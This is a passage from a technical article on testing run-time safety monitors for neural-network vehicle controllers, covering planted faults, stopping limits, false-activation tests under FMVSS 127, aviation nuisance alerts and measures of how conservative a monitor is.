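Collins published videos of the runs with and without monitoring. In the unmonitored runs, nothing corrected the poorly trained network's errors, and the aircraft behaved unsafely, as the team intended for its test. When monitoring was on, the system intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It also intervened in the reverse case, choosing SLOW or HALT based on the predicted distance to the centreline.

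These were demonstrations only. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) concludes from them that the design can maintain safety when the network has defects, and *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) also calls the work a demonstration. Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of runs, the distances from the runway edge or the share of missed interventions. The experiment therefore shows that this design can catch this kind of defect, but not how reliably.

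Later work at NASA suggests what went wrong at 16:00. He and Schumann were given trained networks for the same task and found that performance dropped after 14:00. The network they analysed had been trained only on images taken at 9:00. In the afternoon, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and centreline tracking effectively stopped working. He and Schumann derived a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. The period between 14:00 and 14:30 would be a good time to test the monitor, because the rule still allows operation then but performance has already dropped.

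### When the monitor must halt the aircraft

To score such runs, a tester needs to know the latest point at which a halt still works. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and has 8 m of room on each side of the centreline. It points 5 degrees away from the line, and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. (All figures in this example are assumed.)

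The aircraft rolls 5 m during the delay and another 25 m while braking. Over those 30 m it drifts 30 × sin 5° = 2.6 m sideways, so the monitor must halt it before it is 8 − 2.6 = 5.4 m off the centreline. In general, the limit is

y = W − (vτ + v²/2a) sin θ

where W is the room on one side, v the speed, τ the delay, a the braking deceleration and θ the heading error. At 5 m/s, the aircraft needs only 8.75 m to stop and drifts less than 0.8 m, so the limit moves out to about 7.2 m.

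In each test case derived from the limit, the aircraft starts at the given distance from the centreline, and a scripted controller holds the 5-degree error.

| Speed | Starting distance | Final distance if the monitor halts at once | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m | 7.6 m | Whether the monitor decides within 0.4 s |
| 10 m/s | 5.4 m | 8.0 m | The limit itself |
| 10 m/s | 5.8 m | 8.4 m | Behaviour when a halt comes too late |
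| 5 m/s | 6.8 m | 7.6 m | Whether the monitor decides within 1 s |
| 5 m/s | 7.2 m | 8.0 m | The limit itself |
| 5 m/s | 7.6 m | 8.4 m | Behaviour when a halt comes too late |

If the aircraft leaves the runway, the monitor has missed an intervention if the run started at 5.0 m, but not if it started at 5.8 m, where no halt could have kept the aircraft on the runway. The outcome of runs at the limit depends on a few centimetres of braking distance, so the tester should repeat them with small variations and expect mixed results.

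The suite also needs runs that begin on the centreline. In these runs, the aircraft takes about six seconds at 10 m/s to reach the limit, and the monitor has to detect the error as it develops.

The SLOW command has an earlier limit than HALT. The aircraft drifts about 2.1 m sideways while slowing from 10 to 5 m/s, including the delay. If the monitor then has to halt it, another half-second passes and the aircraft drifts 0.8 m more. SLOW therefore leaves enough room for a later HALT only if the monitor issues it before the aircraft reaches about 5.2 m. Between 5.2 and 5.4 m, the monitor must issue HALT immediately, and a test in that band shows whether it does.

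Test cases like these can also expose a badly chosen rule. One example monitoring rule from He and colleagues raises an alarm when the heading error stays above 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. At 5 m/s, the top speed in another of their example rules, the aircraft would move 8.7 m sideways in that time, which is more than the room available in this calculation. Their design combines many rules, so a suite should check that another rule acts sooner.

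### Faults in the mission commands

A vehicle can fail its task without coming near an edge or another vehicle. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) planted faults in the high-level commands of a car on a simulated motorway. The car had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. A faulty command could make it fail any of these requirements without a collision.

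Each fault had a type, a condition that activated it, a duration, a severity and an expected harm. The faults began near checkpoints, zone boundaries and points where the budget was tight, because a fault elsewhere might not matter. Some persisted and others partly cleared. Tsai and Hariri ran six configurations 108 times each, with the same traffic, layouts and fault schedules.

| Configuration | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults | Fallback activations per run |
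|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex design for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Monitor that predicts driving safety and mission progress | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

Even with no monitor, 44 per cent of the missions succeeded, so many of the faults did not need an intervention. The best monitor saved a net half, roughly, of the missions that would have failed. The three configurations that covered only driving safety scored zero on the mission faults, which they could not have detected without information about checkpoints or fuel.

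The monitor of the current state detected 41 per cent of the faults, but the car completed no more missions with it than with no monitor, because the monitor often intervened after the mission was already in serious trouble.

When the best monitor predicted one step ahead, it detected 97 per cent of future problems but completed only 52 per cent of missions. When it predicted four steps ahead, detection fell to 86 per cent and completion rose to 72 per cent. Ranking the versions by detection rate would therefore have favoured the one that completed the fewest missions.

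The planner in the main study followed fixed rules. A small pilot replaced it with a neural network trained to drive on a motorway, with 36 runs per configuration. The network completed 28 per cent of missions alone, 25 per cent with the Simplex design and 75 per cent with the new monitor, each with a margin of error of about 15 points. The improvement with the new monitor is too large to be noise. The main study's stated margin of about 9 points is probably too narrow, because its 108 runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts, and so resemble each other more than 108 separate situations would.

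### A pilot as the unsafe controller

A human can also act as the bad controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests in five flights of the VISTA, a modified F-16. The flights took place with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in September 2024. The pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, while a filter called Guardrails corrected the commands.

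The filter uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety margin that must never fall below zero. It repeatedly simulates the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin during that simulated turn is h. The filter then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

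The constant β sets how sharply the filter takes over. Far from a limit, h is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies freely. At the limit, h is 0, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. Control shifts gradually between the two, rather than in a single step as it would with an ordinary switch.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between these limits, and the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary of a closed airspace. The filter turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary and, for about 25 seconds, suppressed the pilot's hard rolls towards the other side. In the longest test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits at once.

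Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but the g-force went slightly outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g. The filter had limited the commanded g-force, and the aircraft briefly overshot the command. Some of the tests would have failed under a criterion that allowed no overshoot. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control shifted rapidly between pilot and filter. A tester who recorded only whether the altitude limit held would have missed the bobbing.

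The flights are valuable because they took place in a real aircraft against an opponent who could change tactics. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, whose commands can jump several times a second in a way a pilot's hand cannot. Fourteen hand-picked tests also cannot provide a failure rate.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The faults planted in all of these tests may be unlike those that occur by accident. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) examined this in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, using 86 real bugs from public collections. Starting from the corrected version of each program or data set, they planted artificial faults, some in the data or the training program before training and others directly in the trained network. They then compared the test inputs that exposed the artificial fault with those that exposed the real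 one.

For most kinds of fault planted before training, an input that exposed the artificial fault was more likely than not to expose the real one too. But the set of inputs that exposed the artificial fault overlapped only a little with the set that exposed the real one. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the typical overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25 for these faults and below 0.20 for faults planted after training. The match was poorest for bugs in the data.

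These results support Collins's choice of a badly trained network over, for example, one with scrambled weights. They also show that even the better kind of planted fault only roughly resembles a real one. But Ahmed and colleagues studied errors on individual inputs, not vehicle paths, and very different errors on individual pictures can steer an aircraft towards the same edge.

The usual reply to the objection is that planted faults test how the monitor responds, not how often the controller fails. This reply is convincing for a monitor that measures the vehicle's position. When the aircraft is 5.0 m off the centreline and pointing outwards, the GPS monitor receives the same measurements whether the cause is a lack of afternoon images or a typing error in the training program.

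The reply is much less convincing for a monitor that examines the network or its input images, because it may respond to one cause of failure and miss another. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared several monitors on 265 failures of a simulated car. Some failures occurred in bad weather with a sound network, and others in sunshine with deliberately defective networks.

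One of the monitors, SelfOracle, measures only how familiar the camera picture is. On average, it predicted 95 per cent of the failures in extreme weather but only 57 per cent of those with a defective network, where the pictures were ordinary and it had little to detect. Three seconds before the failure, it predicted 41 per cent of the failures with a defective network.

Grewal and colleagues also tried an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the warning. With ten networks, it predicted 95 per cent of the failures caused by defects and all of those in extreme weather. The two monitors would have scored almost equally in a suite that contained only extreme weather. The ensemble's networks were themselves well trained, so they may have reacted to the unusual view from a car that was already leaving its lane. No fallback took over in these runs, so the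 percentages measure only how often the ensemble warned of a failure.

A suite should plant several kinds of fault and report a separate score for each. These scores alone do not show what share of real faults a monitor will miss, because that also depends on how common each kind is. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 planted faults may miss far more or far fewer than 10 per cent of real ones.

### When the fallback cannot save the vehicle

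Some runs should begin too late for any rescue. Examples are the start at 5.8 m and, from Hobbs and colleagues, a wingman that is already at the minimum distance and closing too fast. Such runs can still separate a good monitor from a bad one, because a late intervention may reduce the harm. An aircraft that brakes immediately from 5.8 m crosses the runway edge at about 4.4 m/s instead of 10 m/s, so the tester can score these runs by the speed at the edge.

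In other runs, the monitor acts in time but the fallback does not. *SOTER* (2018), which presents a programming framework for robots with run-time assurance, reports a stress test of a drone over 104 hours of simulated flight. The fallback took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched control but the computer had not run the fallback soon enough. A tester who logged only the monitor's decisions would have recorded these 34 crashes as correct interventions. The developers expected a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, to prevent such crashes.

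A fallback can also start promptly and still be too weak. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions for their best monitor, and the fallback had activated in all of them. It could only follow the lane cautiously and slow down, and 21 of the failures happened in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri mainly blame the fallback, but detection was late or absent in nine of the 30 missions, and a fallback can activate too late to prevent a failure. Repeating each failed run with earlier handovers would help to identify the cause. If an earlier handover succeeds, the monitor was too slow, but if none does, the vehicle needs a better fallback.

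### Faults that blind the controller and the monitor together

Dirt on a camera lens can affect the network and a camera-based monitor at the same time. He and colleagues simulated dirt with a black square on the picture. The square did no harm in many positions, but the risk of failure was considerable or high when it covered certain areas near the horizon or close to the front wheel. In later tests by He and Schumann, a second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so their monitor switches to it when dirt covers a critical area. A suite should test dirt in different positions, since a single position could make the system look much safer or more fragile than it is.

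The Collins design had GPS and inertial monitors that did not need the camera, but the three estimates were not fully independent. According to Cofer, the system used the camera monitor's estimate to reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate of the other two. If the image processing mistook the edge of a shadow for the centreline and reported a position 2 m too close to the middle, a reset could pass that error to the GPS monitor, and from there to the inertial one. All three estimates would then agree but be wrong. In the stopping example, a HALT at a reported 5.4 m would come at an actual 7.4 m, and the aircraft would stop 2 m beyond the edge. A tester can check for this by planting a false line just before a reset and then letting a defective network steer.

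Another test case is losing two sensors at once. If GPS fails while the lens is dirty, only the inertial monitor is left, and its errors grow quickly. An acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² causes a position error of 1 m after 10 seconds and 4 m after 20. The correct response is to halt within a few seconds, before the error exceeds the safety margin. A monitor that lets the aircraft keep taxiing on the inertial estimate may pass a short test but fail a longer one.

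Testers can find more of these faults by listing everything that the controller, the monitor and the fallback share, such as a lens, a power supply, a computer or training data. The SelfOracle monitor, for example, learned what familiar images look like from the same images used to train the driving network. If those images have wrong steering labels, the network learns to steer badly, but the monitor still classifies the images as normal.

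## Testing that the monitor leaves a sound controller alone

A monitor that intervenes too readily can catch every planted fault, so the suite also needs runs in which the controller is sound.

### What an unnecessary intervention costs

Braking for no reason can cause a crash. Suppose a car travels at 80 km/h with another car 20 m behind it, and its monitor suddenly brakes at 0.8 g, close to the limit on a dry road. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap has already shrunk to about 11 m and the cars are closing at almost 12 m/s. Even if the second driver then brakes just as hard, the cars collide about a second later. If the monitor had braked at only 0.25 g, the gap would have shrunk by less than 3 m in that time, and moderate braking by the second driver would have prevented the crash. (All figures in this example are assumed.)

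A taxiing aircraft that stops unnecessarily may block the runway. If an aircraft lands every two minutes, a three-minute stop on the runway forces at least one crew to break off its approach.

People may also stop relying on the system. Before the F-16 had automatic ground collision avoidance, engineers fitted it with six manual warning systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these systems often warned too early, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. Burns, whose team worked on the automatic replacement, said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. False alarms were only part of the reason, since a warning also cannot help a pilot who has passed out.

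The tolerable number of unnecessary interventions depends on the vehicle and on how many crashes the monitor prevents. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft with lifts. A lift door that reopens when nobody is in the way is a minor nuisance, and passengers can take the stairs, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone.

### Building hard safe runs

Most safe runs are too easy to test a monitor for false alarms. A car alone on an empty road gives the monitor nothing to react to, so 10,000 such runs without an alarm reveal little. Easy runs can also hide a high false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises false alarms in 200 of 1,000 difficult safe runs, its rate is 20 per cent, but adding 9,000 easy runs without alarms reduces it to 2 per cent. A suite should therefore score the difficult runs separately.

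One way to build a difficult safe run is to take a dangerous scenario and change one parameter until it is just safe. In the car-following example, the crude controller avoided a collision when the follower started at 25 m/s but not when it started at 30 m/s, so the boundary lies between those speeds.

The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² while the gap falls from 60 to 40 m, and then brakes at the same rate. If r is the closing speed at the start, the square of the closing speed grows to r² + 120 before braking begins. The follower then needs (r² + 120)/6 metres to stop closing, so the smallest gap is

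40 − (r² + 120)/6 = 20 − r²/6

A gap below 5 m counts as a collision, so the controller crashes if r exceeds about 9.5 m/s, or equivalently if the starting speed exceeds about 29.5 m/s.

| Follower's starting speed | Smallest gap with the controller alone | Correct response from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 15.8 m | None |
| 27 m/s | 11.8 m | None |
| 28 m/s | 9.3 m | None |
| 29 m/s | 6.5 m | None |
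| 30 m/s | 3.3 m (collision) | Intervene |

The formula assumes that the controller reacts instantly. A simulator that advances in steps of a tenth of a second will put the boundary in a slightly different place, and most scenarios have no formula. The tester can instead find the boundary with baseline runs, trying 27.5 m/s first and halving the interval that contains the boundary with each run. Five runs narrow the interval from 5 m/s to less than 0.2 m/s.

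Next, the tester adds the monitor and lowers the speed from 29 m/s until the monitor stops intervening. If it intervenes at 28 m/s but not at 27, it keeps a buffer of between 4 and 7 m beyond the collision distance. The monitor needs some buffer because its measurements contain errors. If its distance reading can be wrong by 2 m, it cannot reliably distinguish the run at 29 m/s from the one at 30. But a monitor that still intervenes at 25 m/s has a buffer of more than 10 m and will probably interrupt a lot of ordinary driving.

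The same approach works for the behaviour of other road users. A scenario in which a pedestrian walks towards the road and steps off the kerb becomes a hard safe case if the pedestrian instead stops half a metre short of the kerb. Only one thing should change between the two runs, so that any difference in the monitor's response can be attributed to that change.

Testers can also use harmless objects that look like hazards. Radar often measures height poorly, so a metal plate on the road or a sign above it can look like a stopped car. In camera images, steam or a drifting plastic bag may look solid. On a bend, a car parked beside the road can be straight ahead for a moment. The edge of a shadow could cause a camera-based monitor to report wrongly that a taxiing aircraft has left the centreline.

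Each test with a harmless object needs a counterpart with a dangerous one. Otherwise, a monitor that ignores everything low on the road would pass the metal plate test but let the vehicle hit a fallen crate.

### The US emergency-braking standard

The US rule for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), is one of the few legal standards that include tests for unnecessary interventions. It covers cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. The driver is the controller here, and the braking system is both monitor and fallback. The tests use a complete vehicle on a track, so they apply whether a neural network or handwritten code detects the obstacle.

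The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* describes two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 m wide, 3.7 m long and 25 mm thick, of the kind used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary dummy cars with 4.5 m between their nearest front wheels. A car 1.9 m wide would have about 1.3 m to spare on each side.

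Both tests take place at 80 km/h in daylight, with and without braking by the driver. In the runs with braking, the driver presses the pedal 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the object, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. These runs can reveal a system that wrongly treats the driver's braking as confirmation of an emergency and adds more braking.

The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's braking would produce. Total deceleration must therefore stay below 0.25 g if the driver isn't braking, and below 0.65 g if the driver is braking at 0.4 g.

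The tests that demand braking are far more varied.

| | Tests that demand braking | False-activation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Set-ups | 8 with another vehicle, 12 with a pedestrian | 2, each with and without braking by the driver |
| Test speed | From 10 to 100 km/h, depending on the test | 80 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, and also darkness for many pedestrian tests | Daylight |
| To pass | No contact | Less than 0.25 g of added deceleration |

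All the tests also exclude many likely causes of false braking. There is no rain, fog or smoke, and the road is straight, dry and free of debris. The sensors are clean, and the car never drives towards a low sun. It does not pass under signs, bridges or gantries, and nothing stands within 7.4 m of its path except the objects the test requires. These limits make the results repeatable, but developers have to test the excluded conditions separately, such as a wet motorway with an overhead sign.

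A car can pass the false-activation tests and still annoy its driver, because the criterion covers only braking, not false warnings, and it allows gentle braking. Suppose the car sounds a warning two seconds before the plate, the driver releases the accelerator, and the system brakes at 0.2 g. Ignoring other drag, the car would cross the plate at about 64 km/h instead of 80 and pass the test.

The rest of the standard gives carmakers a reason to make their systems brake early. The collision tests require the car to avoid contact, and NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, refused a request to let cars pass with, for example, five successes in seven runs. An industry group had pointed out that the time to collision at which test cars began to brake varied by at least 0.15 seconds, which is more than 3 m at 80 km/h. Carmakers can allow for this variation by making their cars brake earlier,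 and NHTSA confirmed that the collision tests do not assess when braking starts. Only the two false-activation tests penalise a system that brakes too readily.

Drivers also can't easily turn off a system that brakes when it shouldn't. Carmakers are not allowed to install a control whose only purpose is to switch off emergency braking, except in police vehicles, although the system may switch off in a few situations such as towing. The industry asked for such a control, and NHTSA refused. The ban protects people from drivers who would disable a useful system over a minor annoyance, but it also makes thorough testing for false braking more important.

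The standard is due to apply to most new vehicles from September 2029. After carmakers challenged it in court, the Department of Transportation said in a status report of 23 March 2026 that it was preparing a proposal for two more years of lead time (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The regulator issued that proposal on 24 November 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The 2029 date stands for now, but if the proposal becomes final, the date for large carmakers will move to September 2031.

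NHTSA based the delay mainly on missed braking, since preliminary tests showed that 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

The proposal also includes a request for the public to submit data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Track tests cannot supply a real-world rate. If a type of car brakes needlessly once every 20,000 km, a typical owner might experience this about once a year, and a million such cars would do it about a million times a year. The four false-activation runs cover less than half a kilometre in total. They concentrate on objects likely to trigger false braking, but even a car that brakes for one steel plate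 in 20 has a 90 per cent chance of passing both plate runs if each is done once.

### How aviation limits nuisance alerts

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when it predicts a crash into the ground. Its designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though they acknowledge that putting collision prevention last may seem odd.

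The order determines which requirement takes priority when two conflict. Auto GCAS must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, even though this leaves the pilot without protection, because a manoeuvre based on bad data could cause a crash. It must also stay inactive during landings and aerial refuelling. Each of these rules gives testers a safe scenario in which any intervention counts as a failure.

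The designers also needed to judge whether an intervention came too early, so they measured the time available, which is how long the system could still wait before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their ratings, the researchers set the threshold at 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

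Suppose an aircraft descends at 100 m/s and needs 300 m of height to recover. At 600 m above the ground, it has (600 − 300)/100 = 3 seconds before it must begin recovering, so an automatic recovery would be a nuisance. The system should wait until the aircraft is below 450 m and must act before it reaches 300 m.

| Pilot's action in the test | Correct response from the system |
|---|---|
| Pulls up at 500 m | None |
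| Pulls up at 460 m | None |
| Never pulls up | Recovery that starts between 450 and 300 m |

The run at 460 m is the hardest because the system must stay inactive until a tenth of a second before it may act. A real test suite would also vary the speed, bank angle and terrain.

The threshold is based on what pilots find comfortable, so a learned controller needs its own. A network might fly a sound approach with only one second available, and a monitor using the pilots' threshold would interrupt it. But time available is still a useful measure for any vehicle whose fallback has a predictable effect.

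Auto GCAS also lets pilots switch it off or choose between a normal mode and one with smaller safety buffers for low-level flying. Testers should run the hard safe scenarios in both modes, since results from one do not apply to the other.

A version for light aircraft shows how much testers can miss if they measure only protection. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated a NASA ground collision system in more than 60,000 different conditions, and it prevented a ground collision in 98.5 per cent of them. They then used more than 3,000 hours of position reports from over 8,000 real flights to calculate when the system would have taken over. It would have done so unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of the flights, or about one affected flight for every 75 minutes in the air.

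The activations were especially common near airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground on purpose. Examples included a touch-and-go, in which an aircraft lands and immediately takes off again, and a practice emergency landing. Engineers can suppress the system near runways, but in one example the suppression failed and the system activated repeatedly. Errors in the recorded data also caused some false activations, so the rate might be lower in a real aircraft with better measurements.

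Replaying recorded flights works well for checking a monitor for false alarms, although it is a poor test of a controller. The recording shows what happened without an intervention, so if the flight ended safely, a takeover would have been unnecessary. It cannot show how the takeover would have affected the aircraft or others nearby. Car developers could run a monitor on recorded drives in the same way.

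Systems that prevent collisions between aircraft have a similar problem near airports. Away from airports, two aircraft that pass within 2 km of each other may be dangerously close, so a system might raise an alert if it predicts this within 35 seconds. In the circuit around a small airport, aircraft routinely fly in opposite directions on parallel legs perhaps 1.5 km apart. At 50 m/s each, they would trigger that alert when they were still more than 3 km apart, on almost every circuit. (These figures are invented.)

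In 2026, Reliable Robotics tested this kind of system with an autonomous Cessna Caravan, under a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company staged encounters with other aircraft in and around the circuit at Hollister Municipal Airport in California. AIN's *Reliable Completes FAA Detect-and-avoid Flight Tests Near Airports* reports that ACAS X, the FAA's new collision-avoidance system, behaved differently near the airport than en route. Reliable says this difference matches how pilots adjust their procedures near airports.

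The system must respond differently near an airport to avoid nuisance alerts, but a different response does not prove that it avoids them, and AIN gives no alert counts. The tests also covered the boundary between en route and airport airspace. A test suite should do the same, because a monitor that changes its thresholds may raise a false alarm or miss a real danger as it switches.

### Measuring how conservative a monitor is

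A monitor is conservative if it forbids actions or conditions that are safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest several measures of this, including how long the fallback is in control, how much it changes the commands, and whether it acts only near a real limit.

Another suggested test is to measure how large a set of conditions the monitor allows. For the car approaching a wall, the highest safe speed at distance d with braking deceleration a is √(2ad). A monitor that assumes the brakes are only half as strong allows no more than √(ad), 71 per cent of the true limit, so it rejects 29 per cent of the safe speeds at every distance. That may be wise on a wet road, but on a dry one it constantly causes unnecessary interventions.

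The simplest measure is the share of time that the learned controller keeps control. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) sought to maximise this share in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. They started from the premise that the Simplex rule, which requires that the fallback can always rescue the vehicle, misses safe opportunities to use the learned controller.

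For example, suppose the fallback can only brake in the car's current lane. Braking halfway through an overtaking manoeuvre would leave the car beside a lorry and facing oncoming traffic. The rule would therefore never let the car begin to overtake, even under a controller that always completes the manoeuvre safely.

Miller and colleagues trained a neural network to choose between the two controllers at each step. The network earns one point for each step in which the untrusted controller is in charge. Each later point is worth slightly less, by a factor of γ = 0.995 per step, so even an endless run is worth at most 1/(1 − γ) = 200 points. For entering an unsafe state, the penalty is

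1/(γᵀ(1 − γ))

where T is the maximum number of steps. With 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points. Even at the very end of the run, where points have lost most of their value, it still cancels out 200 points. No unsafe run can therefore come out ahead of a safe one.

The safety guarantee holds only for the best possible switching rule, which a trained network only approximates. The team therefore tested the networks during training and chose the best performer among those that had stayed safe. They then compared it with an all-paths rule like the one in RTAEval. The table gives the average share of time the untrusted controller was in charge, over 100 randomised runs of each scenario.

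| Scenario | Trained switching rule | All-paths rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft following another near obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 47% | 54% |

Neither rule allowed a safety violation in these runs. The trained rule was much less conservative in three scenarios and more conservative in two, so its training had not found the best rule for those two.

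The share of time the untrusted controller is in control needs to be reported with a safety result, as other runs from the same study show. In two car-following runs, a single-path rule left the untrusted controller in control for 66 and 67 per cent of the time, but both runs violated the safety limit. But when the vehicle followed a turning leader, the single-path rule stayed safe and left the untrusted controller in control for 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 48 to 53 per cent for the trained rule.

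A high share of time for the untrusted controller also does not guarantee good performance. Miller and colleagues trained a second version that was rewarded for keeping the right position behind the leader. In the car-following scenario, it used the untrusted controller only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the first version. The average following distance was almost the same, at 11.6 and 12.3. The fallback could evidently do nearly all of the car-following, so returning control to the untrusted controller gained little.

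The trained rule has a more serious weakness when the controller is learned. It can allow a state from which the fallback would fail, because it has learned to rely on the untrusted controller to get the vehicle out. That was reasonable in the study, where the controllers followed fixed formulas, but a neural network that receives an unfamiliar image halfway through overtaking may not complete the manoeuvre. Testers should therefore inject faults in these states before they accept a higher share of time as an improvement.

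The share of time under the learned controller also depends on how safe that controller is. If it would crash without help, some of the time under the fallback is necessary, so a share of 65 per cent does not mean that all of the other 35 per cent was unnecessary. To measure only unnecessary interventions, the tester should calculate the share over runs that the controller would complete safely without the monitor, where the ideal is 100 per cent.

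Later work, such as Tsai and Hariri's study of faulty mission commands, also compares monitors by whether the vehicle completes its task. But their test suite contained faults throughout, so it does not show how a monitor behaves with a sound controller.

### Graded responses and rapid switching

A monitor that can respond in stages may raise more false alarms and still cause less disruption. The taxiing aircraft's SLOW command, for example, still allows a later HALT but causes little delay if the alarm was false. Suppose a needless SLOW delays the aircraft by 10 seconds, and a needless HALT delays it by three minutes because the crew must ask for permission to continue. The two designs below are invented.

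| | Needless SLOW | Needless HALT | Average delay per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SLOW and HALT | 10% of runs | 0.5% of runs | 1.9 s |
| With HALT only | — | 3% of runs | 5.4 s |

The design with both commands interferes more than three times as often but causes about a third of the delay. A suite should therefore report each level of response separately, along with the delay it causes. The 0.25 g limit in FMVSS 127 separates levels only crudely, since gentle braking passes and harder braking fails.

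A monitor with graded responses can also slow the car slightly for every parked vehicle, which may never exceed a limit on braking but could make a journey much longer. Comparing the travel time with the baseline run reveals the delay.

Rapid switching is another fault that a simple count handles badly. Suppose a monitor takes over when the time to collision falls below three seconds and returns control as soon as it rises above three. The fallback brakes briefly, the controller accelerates again, and the cycle may repeat every second. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such abrupt changes can wear out the vehicle's moving parts, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

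Hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for taking and returning control, is a common way to reduce repeated switching between the controller and the fallback. The monitor might take over when the measurement falls below three seconds but return control only when it rises above five. The drawback is that the fallback stays in charge for longer after each alarm. The tester can try several return thresholds and plot the number of switches against the share of time the controller is in charge. The most revealing runs hold the vehicle close to the threshold for about a minute, with realistic sensor noise, because small errors then push the measurement back and forth across it.

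The effect of a single false alarm also depends on how the monitor returns control. If the alarm comes 10 seconds into a one-minute run and the fallback keeps control for two seconds, the learned controller still drives for 97 per cent of the run. If the design requires a human to reset the system and nobody does so before the run ends, that share falls to 17 per cent, even though the number of false alarms is the same.

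Testers must also decide what counts as one intervention. Twenty switches in 20 seconds could count as twenty false alarms or as a single episode, so teams that count differently will report very different rates for the same monitor. One workable rule is to merge interventions less than five seconds apart into one episode and also report the number of switches in each episode.

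## Testing conditions outside the training data

Unfamiliarity only roughly predicts error, so novelty and failure need separate tests. A monitor that stops the vehicle whenever the camera image looks new will interrupt many runs that would have ended safely.

### Novelty without failure, and failure without novelty

| Input | Controller | Taxiing example | Driving example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
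| Familiar | Copes | Taxiing at 9:00 with a network trained at 9:00 | Following a car on a dry road | None |
| Familiar | Fails | Following a painted marking that the network mistakes for the centreline | Crashing at an ordinary junction | Intervene |
| Unfamiliar | Copes | Taxiing at noon with a network trained at 9:00 | Passing a strange object in the next lane | None |
| Unfamiliar | Fails | Taxiing at 15:00, when the aircraft's shadow falls on the runway | Hitting a wall that carries a picture of a road | Intervene |

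A network that He and Schumann trained on morning pictures failed in the afternoon but steered the aircraft better around noon than in the morning. The light at noon differs from that at 9:00, so a detector could correctly classify the noon pictures as unfamiliar and halt the aircraft when the network steered best.

Suppose a suite has 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar runs, and the controller alone fails in 10 of the familiar runs and 150 of the unfamiliar ones. A detector sorts every run correctly and intervenes in all the unfamiliar ones. It makes 150 necessary interventions and 350 unnecessary ones, and it does nothing in the 10 familiar runs that fail. Its score for detecting novelty is 100 per cent, but it interrupts 42 per cent of the runs that would have been safe. (The figures are invented.)

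Stopping can still be reasonable if nobody has tested the controller at noon, because it might not cope and a halt on the taxiway is much less serious than an accident. This argument is no longer persuasive once baseline runs at noon have gone well.

### Holding conditions out of training

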